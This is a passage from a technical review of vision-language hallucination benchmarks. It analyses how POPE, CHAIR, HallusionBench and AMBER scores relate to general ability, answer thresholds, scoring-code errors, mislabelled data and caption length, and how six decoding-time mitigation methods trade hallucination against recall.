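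| MMStar (general visual skills) | 0.81 |
| HallusionBench | 0.75 |

The correlation for HallusionBench is the lowest of the four, but with 23 models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.89, so the difference could be due to chance. The HallusionBench correlation is higher than most of the correlations between hallucination benchmarks in the previous section, although those were measured on other models. PairBench was not compared with POPE or a caption score, so we can't tell from its results whether HallusionBench agrees more with other hallucination tests than with image comparison.

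Scores on HallusionBench also rise with model size. *InternVL3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives scores of 41.4 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 57.1 for 38 billion and 59.1 for 78 billion. Each score is the average of the benchmark's three accuracy measures, according to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), a report on the previous generation. On MMHal-Bench, however, some InternVL3 models did slightly worse than their predecessors, though such small declines on a 96-question test could easily be noise.

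*WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) ranked more than 20 models by users' votes on their answers. Of the older benchmarks it examined, MM-Vet (a general test of combined visual skills), MMMU and MMStar matched that ranking best, ahead of HallusionBench. This could mean that HallusionBench measures something more specific than overall quality, or just that it is a noisier measure of overall quality.

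The evidence on POPE is less precise. *ChEF* (2023) found that hallucination scores correlated strongly with accuracy on MMBench in early models. It also found that some of those models favoured particular answer letters on MMBench. LLaVA, for example, chose D more readily than C. Models with strong answer preferences would tend to do badly on both multiple-choice and yes/no tests, so part of the correlation might come from the format.

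*To See or To Please* (2026) ran nine newer models on POPE and on a mixture of four other kinds of task. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on both, with Pixtral-12B last on each and the Qwen3 models at the top of POPE. Each model answered 600 POPE questions, and accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 88.5%. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the order in the middle is uncertain.

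Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, collected the scores of 108 vision-language models on 176 datasets, including POPE, then hid some scores and predicted them from the rest. They represented each model and each dataset by a short list of numbers, and predicted a score by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The predictions beat simpler methods whenever more than 10% of the scores were visible. A model's results on some tests therefore help predict its results on others. But this does not imply a single general ability, because each list can hold several numbers, and good predictions over 176 datasets do not guarantee good ones for POPE.

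The clearest exception to the general pattern is CRPE, a multiple-choice test of hallucinated relations between objects. Suzuki and Ozawa (2025), in *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, averaged the ranks of 27 models over 26 benchmarks. The rankings on MMStar and MMBench were close to this average. The rankings on CRPE matched it less well, as did those on tests of reading charts and documents, so CRPE may measure something distinct.

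A weak correlation with general ability can also indicate noise, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of redundant benchmarks. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated POPE's images and found that correcting the labels noticeably changed the ranking of models. Wrong labels would lower POPE's correlation with general ability without making the benchmark a purer measure of fabrication.

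### Removing general ability

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would agree among models of equal ability. The first step is to predict each score from an ability score *Z* and keep the residuals, the parts that *Z* doesn't predict. In standardized units, the residuals of *X* have a variance of 1 − *r*xz², those of *Y* have a variance of 1 − *r*yz², and the covariance between the two sets is *r*xy − *r*xz × *r*yz. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the partial correlation:

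- partial correlation = (*r*xy − *r*xz × *r*yz) ÷ √((1 − *r*xz²) × (1 − *r*yz²))

Across Long and colleagues' eight models, hallucination scores on POPE and on captions had a rank correlation of 0.62. No ability score is available for the same models, but suppose that both hallucination scores correlate with ability at 0.75, as HallusionBench scores did with image comparison scores. Ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625, between them. The partial correlation would be (0.62 − 0.5625) ÷ (1 − 0.5625), or about 0.13, so little of the agreement would remain after controlling for ability.

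The result is different for the nine models on AMBER, where wrong "yes" answers about absent objects correlated with fabrication in captions at 0.80. The same assumption leaves a partial correlation of 0.54. Both results depend heavily on the assumed link with ability:

| Assumed correlation of each score with ability | POPE and captions (observed 0.62) | AMBER questions and captions (observed 0.80) |
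|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.85 | −0.37 | 0.28 |

There are too few models to tell whether the scores separate hallucination from general ability, even if their correlation with ability were known. If that correlation were 0.75, the 95% intervals would run from −0.69 to 0.80 for POPE and captions and from −0.26 to 0.90 for AMBER.

Controlling for general ability can also reveal agreement that the raw correlations obscure. Suppose two fabrication scores correlate at 0.75 with each other and each correlate at 0.64 with chart reading, and all three scores correlate at 0.80 with ability. The 0.75 is only slightly higher than the 0.64. After controlling for ability, the fabrication scores still correlate at 0.31 with each other, but their correlation with chart reading is zero, which would be good evidence of discriminant validity.

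Controlling for general ability requires an ability score that is reliable and separate from the hallucination scores. Suppose two tests share only ability, and each correlates with true ability at 0.80. They will correlate with each other at 0.64, and their partial correlation controlling for ability should be zero. But if the ability score has a reliability of 0.80, each test will correlate with it at only about 0.72, and the partial correlation will be 0.26. A researcher could mistake this remainder for a shared tendency to fabricate. Public leaderboards such as OpenVLM include POPE and HallusionBench, so controlling for an overall average that counts them could instead hide a real shared tendency.

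Another way to limit the influence of ability is to compare models of similar size. *CrossCheckGPT* (2024) did something close to this for text, with ten open language models, most of them built on one of two 7-billion-parameter models. It averaged the models' ranks on ten hallucination metrics and correlated individual metrics with that average. The highest correlation was 0.57, for a metric from TruthfulQA, and some were negative. Even ten unrelated metrics would each correlate with their average at about 0.32 (1 ÷ √10), so these metrics had little in common. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but we would expect this weak agreement if scores on such tests usually correlate because models differ in ability.

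### Should hallucination be independent of ability?

A good reply is that better vision should reduce hallucination. A model that can't tell a bench from a car will do badly on MMBench and will also report benches that aren't there, so a fabrication score unrelated to visual ability would be suspicious. On this view, a partial correlation removes too much, because it discards the fabrications caused by poor vision along with the irrelevant effects of ability.

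This reply justifies some overlap, but only with certain abilities. Fabricating objects should be related to recognizing objects, and less closely to mathematics or college-level knowledge once recognition is taken into account. A high correlation between a hallucination score and MMMU is therefore harder to justify than one with a test of object recognition. Poor vision should also cause omissions, not only fabrications. Correlations between scores can reveal distinct abilities. Among the 50 best models, Zhang and colleagues found that recognizing celebrities, which depends on knowledge, was relatively independent of the other MMBench skills.

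Comparing models of different sizes is a rough way to separate vision from general ability, because developers often attach language models of different sizes to similar image encoders. In *Understanding Multimodal Hallucination with Parameter-Free Representation Alignment*, both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.6 on one measure of visual representation quality, but the 13-billion-parameter version was less accurate than the 7-billion one on POPE-style questions about Open Images photographs (73.4% against 76.6%). InstructBLIP showed a larger drop, from 73.2% to 67.5%.

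*VLind-Bench* (2024) found the opposite effect of size in the same two families. It measures how far models rely on language priors, or what is usually true, instead of what the image shows. Larger models relied on these priors less. The exceptions were models trained with RLHF-V, a method that uses human feedback to reduce hallucination, which did better than models of similar or greater size. If hallucination tests measured only general ability, a larger language model should have helped on both tests, and RLHF-V should not have enabled models to outperform larger ones.

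## What besides fabrication moves a yes/no score?

Two models can be equally good at telling which objects are in a photograph and still get different POPE scores, because one answers yes on weaker evidence than the other. Signal detection theory measures this readiness to say yes separately from the ability to tell which objects are present. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the standard version of the theory.

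Suppose the model has some amount of evidence, for each POPE question, that the object is in the image. Present objects usually produce more evidence than absent ones, but the amounts overlap. A half-hidden spoon may produce less evidence of a spoon than a toilet that resembles a sink produces of a sink. The model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for present objects and the average for absent ones, in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the point where the model starts answering yes. Both follow from recall (*r*) and the false-yes rate (*f*):

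- *d′* = z(*r*) − z(*f*)
- *c* = −½ × (z(*r*) + z(*f*))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with a sensitivity of 0 affirms absent objects as often as present ones. A negative threshold means the model leans toward yes, and a positive one means it leans toward no. If a model gives the same answer every time, z is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize individual animals, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions.

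The table below shows what happens on a balanced test when a model's sensitivity stays at 2 and only its threshold changes:

| Threshold | Recall | False-yes rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −0.2 | 88.5% | 21.2% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81.2% | 83.3% |

A mitigation method that moved the threshold from +0.5 to 0 would raise accuracy by 3 points and F1 by 5, but the model would also fabricate more than twice as often. Accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0, while F1 peaks at a threshold that slightly favors yes answers. The first and last rows have the same accuracy, but the false-yes rate is more than four times as high in the last row.

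The best threshold also depends on the share of objects that are present. Accuracy is highest at *c* = ln(absent ÷ present) ÷ *d′*, which is 0 when half are present. If three of the 80 MS-COCO classes are in the image, as is typical for POPE-Complete, the best threshold for the same model is about +1.6. A threshold that suits POPE is therefore much too loose for a full list of objects.

### The same sensitivity with different scores

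The detailed results that Neuhaus and Hein published for 17 open models include a real case of this kind. The last two columns are calculated from their counts:

| Model and POPE setting | Recall | False-yes rate | Accuracy | F1 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, random | 79.7% | 0.7% | 89.5% | 88.4% | 3.3 | +0.82 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, random | 95.9% | 7.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
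| PaliGemma2-3B, adversarial | 79.7% | 4.3% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 2.5 | +0.45 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, adversarial | 95.9% | 33.7% | 81.1% | 83.5% | 2.2 | −0.66 |

In the random setting, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO wrongly answered yes for 107 absent objects, compared with only 10 for PaliGemma2-3B. Yet InternVL's F1 was six points higher, even though the two models had almost the same sensitivity (ability to tell present objects from absent ones). In the adversarial setting, where absent objects are harder to rule out, InternVL's tendency to answer yes hurt its score more, and PaliGemma2-3B scored higher.

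Larger models differ in this way too. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether videos included a moment of contact, which was missing from some of them. Both models had a sensitivity of 0.51. Gemini wrongly answered yes for 67% of the videos without the contact and Qwen for 37%, but their accuracies were similar (58% for Gemini and 60% for Qwen).

Comparing thresholds across POPE settings is risky. Both models in the table appear to lean further toward yes in the adversarial setting, but their recall is identical across settings because all three use the same questions about present objects. Only the absent objects differ, and those in the adversarial setting produce more evidence for yes, which moves the midpoint from which *c* is measured. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found that yes-rates generally rise from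 the random setting to the adversarial one, and took this as a sign that the language model's bias toward yes carries over to harder questions. Harder absent objects would produce the same rise with no change in bias. The paper's finding that yes-rates were high even when the models received no image is better evidence of bias.

### Error rates from published scores

On a balanced test, accuracy and the yes-rate give not only the false-yes rate (yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5) but also recall, because adding their formulas cancels *f*:

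- recall = yes-rate + accuracy − 0.5

The omission rate is 1 minus recall. Some papers report only accuracy and F1, as *ESC* (2026) does for POPE. These are also enough:

- recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − F1)
- false-yes rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

Rounding errors matter more here. If both scores are near 90% and rounded to one decimal place, the recovered rates can be off by about a percentage point.

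Guan and colleagues use a simpler measure of bias for HallusionBench, the yes-rate minus the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. On a balanced test, both this measure and *c* are zero when a model gives as many wrong yes answers as wrong no answers. The measure shows whether a model favors yes or no, but not how accurate it is, since a model with no errors and one that answers at random both score zero.

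### How the program reads the answer

The scoring program can also make a model's threshold appear to move. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) discovered this in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* while trying to reproduce a published mitigation result. Their baseline F1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the adversarial setting was one to nine points higher than the baselines they had planned to compare it with.

Before a model outputs a word, it scores every entry in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, it outputs the entry with the highest score. A program can therefore skip the text and compare the scores for "yes" and "no" directly. But LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has four entries for each of these words, capitalized or lower-case and with or without a preceding space. On 9,000 POPE questions, the model always used the capitalized form with a space. The code that Jayakumar and Thilak examined instead compared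 the lower-case forms without a space.

They scored the same run both ways. The correct method compares the highest score among the four forms of "yes" with the highest among the four forms of "no". On the 3,000 adversarial questions, the results were:

| | All forms | Wrong two entries |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects affirmed | 1,174 | 1,438 |
| Present objects denied | 326 | 62 |
| Absent objects affirmed | 182 | 842 |
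| Absent objects denied | 1,318 | 658 |
| Yes-rate | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| F1 | 82.2% | 76.1% |
| False-yes rate | 12.1% | 56.1% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.95 | 1.58 |
| Threshold, *c* | +0.19 | −0.94 |

The model's answers were the same in both columns, but reading the wrong entries turned 924 of the 1,644 no answers into yes and left every yes unchanged. It changed 81% of the no answers about present objects and 50% of those about absent ones, so even these unused entries carried some information about the image. Most of the change was in the apparent threshold, which moved by more than a standard deviation.

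The apparent false-yes rate more than quadrupled, but F1 fell by only 6.1 points because higher recall offset much of the effect. F1 fell by 5.4 points in the popular setting and 3.2 points in the random setting.

Jayakumar and Thilak then looked at six papers that report POPE gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the adversarial setting, five of the gains were smaller than 6.1 points, ranging from 0.7 to 5.8, and the sixth was 10.8. The papers' baselines for the same model ranged from 73.5% to 82.1%.

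The gains may still be real. None of the six papers states how its program read the answers, and Jayakumar and Thilak could not confirm that any of them used the wrong entries. Programs that search the generated text for "yes" or "no" do not have this problem. A gain is also informative if the paper scored the baseline and the mitigation method the same way. Jayakumar and Thilak ran a compressed, 4-bit version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so they do not substitute their own F1 of 82.2% for the published baselines. The main audit covers only this version of this one model, and the shift could differ at full precision.

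They also tested four other models, and the size of the problem depended on the vocabulary. When they used the eight entry numbers from LLaVA-1.5 to read the answers of Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, F1 was zero, as if the models had always answered no. With the two wrong entries, F1 was about 66.7%, as if they had almost always answered yes. When they looked up the correct entries in each model's own vocabulary, all the models had F1 scores between 80% and 92%.

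### When sensitivity changes with the threshold

Stanislaw and Todorov warn that *d′* is independent of the threshold only if the evidence for present and absent objects follows two normal curves with the same standard deviation. Yes/no answers alone can't show whether it does. Jayakumar and Thilak provide a rough check with an experiment that lowered the model's score for "yes" by the same amount on every question, regardless of the image.

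The false-yes rate fell from 12.1% to 6.1%, and recall from 78.3% to 72.5%. F1 fell by about a point, so the change would have counted as a failure in a paper that used F1 as its main score. The new rates give a *d′* of 2.14, up from 1.95, although nothing had improved the model's vision. This would happen if evidence varied more for present objects than for absent ones, because a stricter threshold would then raise *d′* and a looser one would lower it. The drop to 1.58 in the audit could have the same cause.

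For the same reason, a small rise in *d′* is weak evidence that a mitigation method has improved perception. *CAST* (2026) reports full counts for its method with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the popular setting, wrong yes answers fell from 274 to 120 and wrong no answers rose from 140 to 223. Accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6%, the threshold from −0.21 to +0.18, and *d′* from 2.23 to 2.45. Fabrication in yes/no answers clearly decreased. But *d′* rose about as much as it did with the fixed adjustment, so the model may have become more cautious without getting better at telling present objects from absent ones. The two experiments used different questions, so a proper control would apply a fixed adjustment to CAST's own baseline.

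*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) uses a method that reverses answers a detector flags as likely hallucinations. Its largest gains were for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. The paper describes these gains as recovery from a biased baseline and attributes them to the two models' strong bias toward yes.

A better measure of sensitivity uses the scores behind the answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends AUC, which for POPE would be the probability that a present object gets a higher "yes" score than an absent one. AUC doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

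### Wrong labels

Some of POPE's labels are wrong, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not get a perfect score. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel the objects in all 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions to create RePOPE.

| POPE's label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
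|---|---|---|
| Yes (the same questions in all settings) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels mostly came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involved objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

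Because most of the errors were among the "yes" labels, POPE favoured models that readily answer yes. A model that correctly denied that the scooter was a motorcycle lost a point for an omission. When the labels changed, the models that leaned toward yes mostly dropped in the ranking and the more cautious ones rose:

| Model | Yes-rate, POPE | F1 rank, POPE | F1 rank, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
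| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 52.2% | 7 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 11 | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 13 | 5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between F1 on POPE and F1 on RePOPE is about zero. The original F1 scores were all between 85.7% and 90.1%, so small changes were enough to reorder the models. But the ranking by number of false yes answers hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99. The labels that matter most for fabrication were mostly right, and the F1 ranking was so fragile because F1 combines fabrications and omissions in one score.

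The number of fabrications did nearly double for most models in the random setting. For InternVL2.5-26B-MPO it rose from 107 to 177, so the model must have affirmed at least 70 of the roughly 140 objects that POPE had wrongly labelled as present. The mislabelled objects often closely resembled something in the picture, which made them much harder to rule out than a randomly chosen object.

RePOPE also has limits. The correct answer is now yes for only about 43% of its questions, so the formulas for a balanced test no longer apply exactly, and Neuhaus and Hein warn that accuracy may be biased. Many models also still get more than 90% of both the yes questions and the no questions right.

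### Is a false yes always a fabrication?

One objection to separating out the threshold for answering yes is that a wrong yes is a fabrication whatever its cause. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) takes this view and treats both poor sensitivity and a loose threshold as causes of hallucination.

That is reasonable for yes/no questions, but it is less clear that a loose threshold also produces fabrications in captions, where nobody has suggested an object to the model. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to more than 90% of the questions in HallusionBench and two other tests on which about half the correct answers were yes. They reduced this bias by moving the attention that the last eight of the model's 32 layers gave to the standard text before the image to the image and the question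 instead. This changed yes/no answers much more than other kinds of output, which is evidence that much of the bias comes from the yes/no format.

Familiarity with the images may also affect the answers. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a black patch to cover one object in each of 500 images from the MS-COCO training set, which many models were trained on. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes for 51% of the covered objects. The rate was 36% for Qwen2-VL-72B but only 6% for the much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B. Some of these answers could be reasonable guesses about what is behind the patch, so the test probably overstates how often the models fabricate. But simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states detected that the objects were missing with about 95% accuracy, compared with about 81% for the model's own answers. At least some of the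 false yes answers therefore came from how the model turned its internal information into an answer, not from a lack of visual information.

### The case for yes/no questions

Yes/no questions avoid CHAIR's parsing rules, and Li and colleagues point out that caption length cannot affect the score. Chan and colleagues add that yes/no answers allow objective scoring, whereas tests of free text often depend on a judge model. The questions also take little compute. Jayakumar and Thilak put all 9,000 to LLaVA-1.5-7B in 76 minutes on a laptop graphics card. When they repeated the adversarial questions, 2,998 of the 3,000 answers were the same.

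The yes/no format still needs some parsing rules. *ESC* checks whether a response starts with "yes" or "no", then looks for phrases such as "cannot see", and marks the rest as "unknown". In Jayakumar and Thilak's audit, searching the text worked for most models but made InstructBLIP appear to answer yes every time, because the text did not begin with its answer. InstructBLIP's F1 was 66.7% with text search and between 82% and 88% with score comparison. Parsing errors are easier to find and fix than a judge's mistakes, especially if researchers publish the raw answers.

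Researchers can also correct for the threshold. The simplest way is to report recall and the false-yes rate separately, which requires no new experiments. With access to a model's scores, they can also adjust each model's threshold on a separate set of questions until the model affirms, say, 90% of present objects, then compare false-yes rates. They would need to repeat the adjustment for each prompt, since *Represented but misread* (2026) found that a language model's threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. The adjusted comparison is the right test of a claim that a method improves perception. Someone choosing a model to answer questions needs the false-yes rate at the threshold the model uses in practice.

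## What besides fabrication moves a caption score?

A caption score depends partly on how readily the model mentions low-confidence details, much as a yes/no score depends on the model's threshold for answering yes. A model that mentions only the two most obvious things in a photograph will rarely be wrong, even if its vision is poor.

### Why saying less lowers CHAIR

The caption version of the score, CHAIRs, can only rise as a caption gets longer, because no later sentence can undo a mistake. Suppose each object a model mentions has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. For captions that mention *n* objects:

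- expected CHAIRs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, CHAIRs is 19% for captions with four objects, 34% for eight and 46% for twelve. The object version, CHAIRi, is 5% for all three.

In practice CHAIRi rises too, because objects mentioned later are more often wrong. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, recorded where each object appeared in captions of 500 MS-COCO images. If we pick one invented and one real object at random from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, the invented one comes later, relative to the length of its caption, about 71% of the time. The figures for Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 are almost the same.

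Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, show how much this matters for a score. They captioned 400 images with an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B and changed only the maximum length:

| Limit in tokens | Average words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% |

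If the captions mention objects at a steady rate per word, about 28% of the objects mentioned in the text added between the first and last rows were wrong.

Caption length may also explain why the two versions of CHAIR give conflicting rankings for some newer models, as they did for GPT-4V and Qwen-VL on AMBER. In *FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scores worse than the much older LLaVA-1.5-7B on CHAIRs (57.4% against 49.8%) but better on CHAIRi (10.3% against 14.8%). Qwen3-VL probably writes more detailed captions, though the paper does not give the model's caption length or object recall.

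A model can also lower CHAIRi by leaving out objects that are probably in the image. Omitting an object lowers the expected score whenever the chance that the object is absent is higher than the current CHAIRi. At a CHAIRi of 15%, for example, a model lowers its expected score by omitting an object that has an 80% chance of being there.

Repetition lowers CHAIRi without removing any error, because the score counts every mention. A caption with four correct objects and one invented one has a CHAIRi of 20%, but if it repeats a correct object fifteen more times, CHAIRi falls to 5%. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) report real cases in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*. PAI, a method that makes a model pay more attention to the image, gave LLaVA-1.5 the lowest CHAIRi of the ten decoding settings they compared. But for a photograph of scissors, the model repeated the same sentence about scissors on a table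 over and over. On another model, Shikra, the DoLa method lowered CHAIRs from 61.0% to 50.6%, but 29% of the six-word sequences in its captions were repeats, up from 0.04%.

### Length or running out of things to describe?

Zheng and colleagues asked whether length itself causes the later errors. They cropped 50 images to about a third of their area, relabelled them and captioned them again. In a second experiment they left the images whole, put two sentences describing each image in the prompt and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in the captions in both experiments. When they kept the prompt at four sentences and varied how many described the image, more description again led to earlier errors.

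Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model runs out of objects it can recognize and fills the rest of the caption with objects that would fit the scene. The second experiment supports this fairly well. Once the prompt has covered the obvious objects, the caption begins roughly where it would otherwise have been halfway through. However, the experiments measured where the errors occurred, not how many there were, and 50 images is a small sample. Zheng and colleagues also found that the errors were not random. When they captioned each image with five different prompts, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in at least two of the five captions.

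If this is right, a model should do better if it stops when it has nothing left to describe. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) found signs that when LLaVA-1.5-7B stops depends partly on how much is left to describe. A model ends its text by producing a special end token. This token became more likely when the researchers added noise to the image, which leaves less to describe, and less likely when they added a second image or hid the first part of the caption from the model.

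Yue and colleagues think that training on very detailed captions suppresses this tendency, because it penalizes the model for trying to stop before the training caption ends. To test this, they trained the original LLaVA on different selections of the same data. When they removed the 20% of examples that they expected to discourage stopping the most, its captions shortened from 57.8 words to 45.5 and CHAIRs fell from 35.4% to 27.0%, but object recall also fell, from 64.8% to 58.9%. When they instead removed the 20% expected to discourage stopping the least, captions lengthened to 100.6 words, CHAIRs rose to 46.6% and recall rose to 68.6%. Caption length, hallucination and recall moved together even though the average length of the training captions hardly differed between the two selections.

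### Six mitigation methods on three models

Many papers on mitigation methods report CHAIR without recall. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports both for six methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, AGLA and CAAC adjust which parts of the image influence the text, and CEI and AFTER modify the model's internal states. The same group developed CAAC and CEI.

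They applied each method to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They tested the models with CHAIR on 500 MS-COCO images, the captioning half of AMBER, and MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that are meant to require the image. They used each method's published settings and did not tune them for new models. The table shows the change from the unmodified model, in percentage points except for length, which is in tokens. Hal is AMBER's version of CHAIRs, and Cover is its version of recall.

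| Model and method | CHAIRs | Recall | Length | Hal | Cover | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, VCD | +9.6 | +5.2 | −2.4 | +8.9 | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, M3ID | +7.8 | +0.5 | +16.6 | +11.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC | −3.0 | +0.1 | −21.3 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, CEI | −2.4 | −0.2 | −32.7 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, AGLA | −3.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
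| LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER | −7.2 | −1.8 | +43.3 | −14.7 | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | +7.2 | +0.4 | +13.9 | +12.7 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, M3ID | +9.6 | +2.6 | +6.3 | +12.2 | +8.2 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CAAC | −8.4 | −5.2 | −9.7 | −8.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CEI | −15.6 | −11.0 | −12.8 | −5.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AGLA | +8.6 | −1.4 | +13.2 | +5.4 | +2.3 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AFTER | −7.0 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −1.0 | +2.7 | −0.4 |
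| InstructBLIP, VCD | +8.4 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +4.9 | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| InstructBLIP, M3ID | +19.0 | −1.7 | −0.1 | +8.0 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| InstructBLIP, CAAC | −12.2 | −2.9 | −8.1 | −3.8 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| InstructBLIP, CEI | −20.4 | −6.5 | +0.9 | −8.8 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| InstructBLIP, AGLA | +0.2 | −3.3 | +4.0 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| InstructBLIP, AFTER | −20.2 | −6.3 | −4.4 | −10.6 | −2.2 | +1.1 |

Ten of the 18 changes lowered CHAIRs, and nine of those ten also lowered recall. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression". For LLaVA-NeXT, they report a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall, and 0.70 between Hal and Cover. Each correlation is calculated from seven points (the unmodified model and the six methods), so the 95% interval for the 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. Calculated the same way, the two correlations are 0.90 and 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 and 0.20 for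 InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's weak AMBER correlation comes largely from M3ID, which increased hallucination and reduced coverage.

Correlating the 18 changes with one another gives a small matrix of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed, with two traits (hallucination and coverage) on two sets of images, and MMStar as an outside measure:

| Change in | CHAIRs | Recall | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
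| Recall | 0.73 | | | |
| Hal | **0.85** | 0.68 | | |
| Cover | 0.44 | **0.55** | 0.60 | |
| MMStar | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

The two hallucination scores correlate well (0.85), but both come from checking free captions against a list of objects, so on Campbell and Fiske's scale this is closer to reliability than to validity. Changes in recall, the coverage score for MS-COCO images, correlate more strongly with changes in hallucination on AMBER (0.68) than with changes in coverage on AMBER (0.55). By Campbell and Fiske's rules, recall and hallucination have not behaved like separate traits here. A general readiness to mention objects would produce this pattern. Noise could also contribute, because most of the changes in AMBER coverage are small.

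That readiness is only part of the explanation, because the changes in CHAIRs and Hal still correlate at 0.70 after controlling for the change in recall. So a method that reduces hallucination on one set of images by more than its loss of recall would predict tends to do the same on the other set.

The 18 changes are not independent, because the six for each model share one baseline run and each method appears three times. Any chance error in a baseline run shifts all six changes measured against it. Even if the changes were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.64 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.85 and 0.40 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.73. The contrastive methods increased caption hallucination on all three models, but they don't account for all of the correlation with recall, which is still 0.66 without them.

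MMStar was meant to show whether methods that reduce hallucination also improve vision. If they did, lower CHAIRs would go with higher MMStar scores, giving a negative correlation. The correlation is 0.17, or 0.04 using only the two MMStar categories that test perception, so MMStar gives no evidence that the methods improve vision. But the test had little chance of detecting an improvement, because the unmodified models answered only 32% to 34% of the questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give about 25%. Fazli and colleagues conclude that the methods damage fine-grained perception, where 14 of the 18 scores fell. This is weak evidence of harm, because each category has only 250 questions, which gives its scores a standard error of about 3 points, and the shared baselines make a run of declines more likely by chance.

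### Exceptions

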